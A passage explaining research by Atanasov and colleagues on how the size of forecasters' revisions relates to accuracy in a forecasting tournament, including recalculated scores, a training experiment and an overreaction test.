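To test whether small revisions themselves improved accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger revisions. Shrinking the revisions by up to 30% made the final scores as much as 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20–30% made the scores about 0.3% better, and 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions. Good forecasters therefore made small revisions mostly because their first forecasts were already good, and a poor forecaster who copied them would stay close to a bad first forecast.

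A randomised experiment within the tournament does not settle whether smaller revisions make forecasts more accurate. About half of the participants took an hour of training in how to use base rates, combine sources and update their forecasts. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their revisions were 12% smaller. A statistical analysis attributed 29% of the benefit of training to the smaller revisions. However, the researchers did not randomise the size of the revisions, and the advice on base rates could have improved first forecasts directly, so that they needed smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling people to revise in small steps.

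The forecasts also moved too much according to Augenblick and Rabin's test, even though larger revisions would have slightly improved the final scores. These findings may be compatible because the recalculation scored only each person's last forecast, while the test covered the whole series. Forecasters could have overreacted to weak early news and underreacted to strong later news, as people did with the cards and the basketball games.

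The right size for a revision still depends on the news. Many of the tournament's questions concerned situations that developed gradually, and Atanasov and colleagues expect that small revisions may be less useful in sport or drug trials, where a single event can sharply change the likely outcome. Someone forecasting whether a president will leave office by May should raise the probability slightly after a bad poll and almost to certainty after a resignation.
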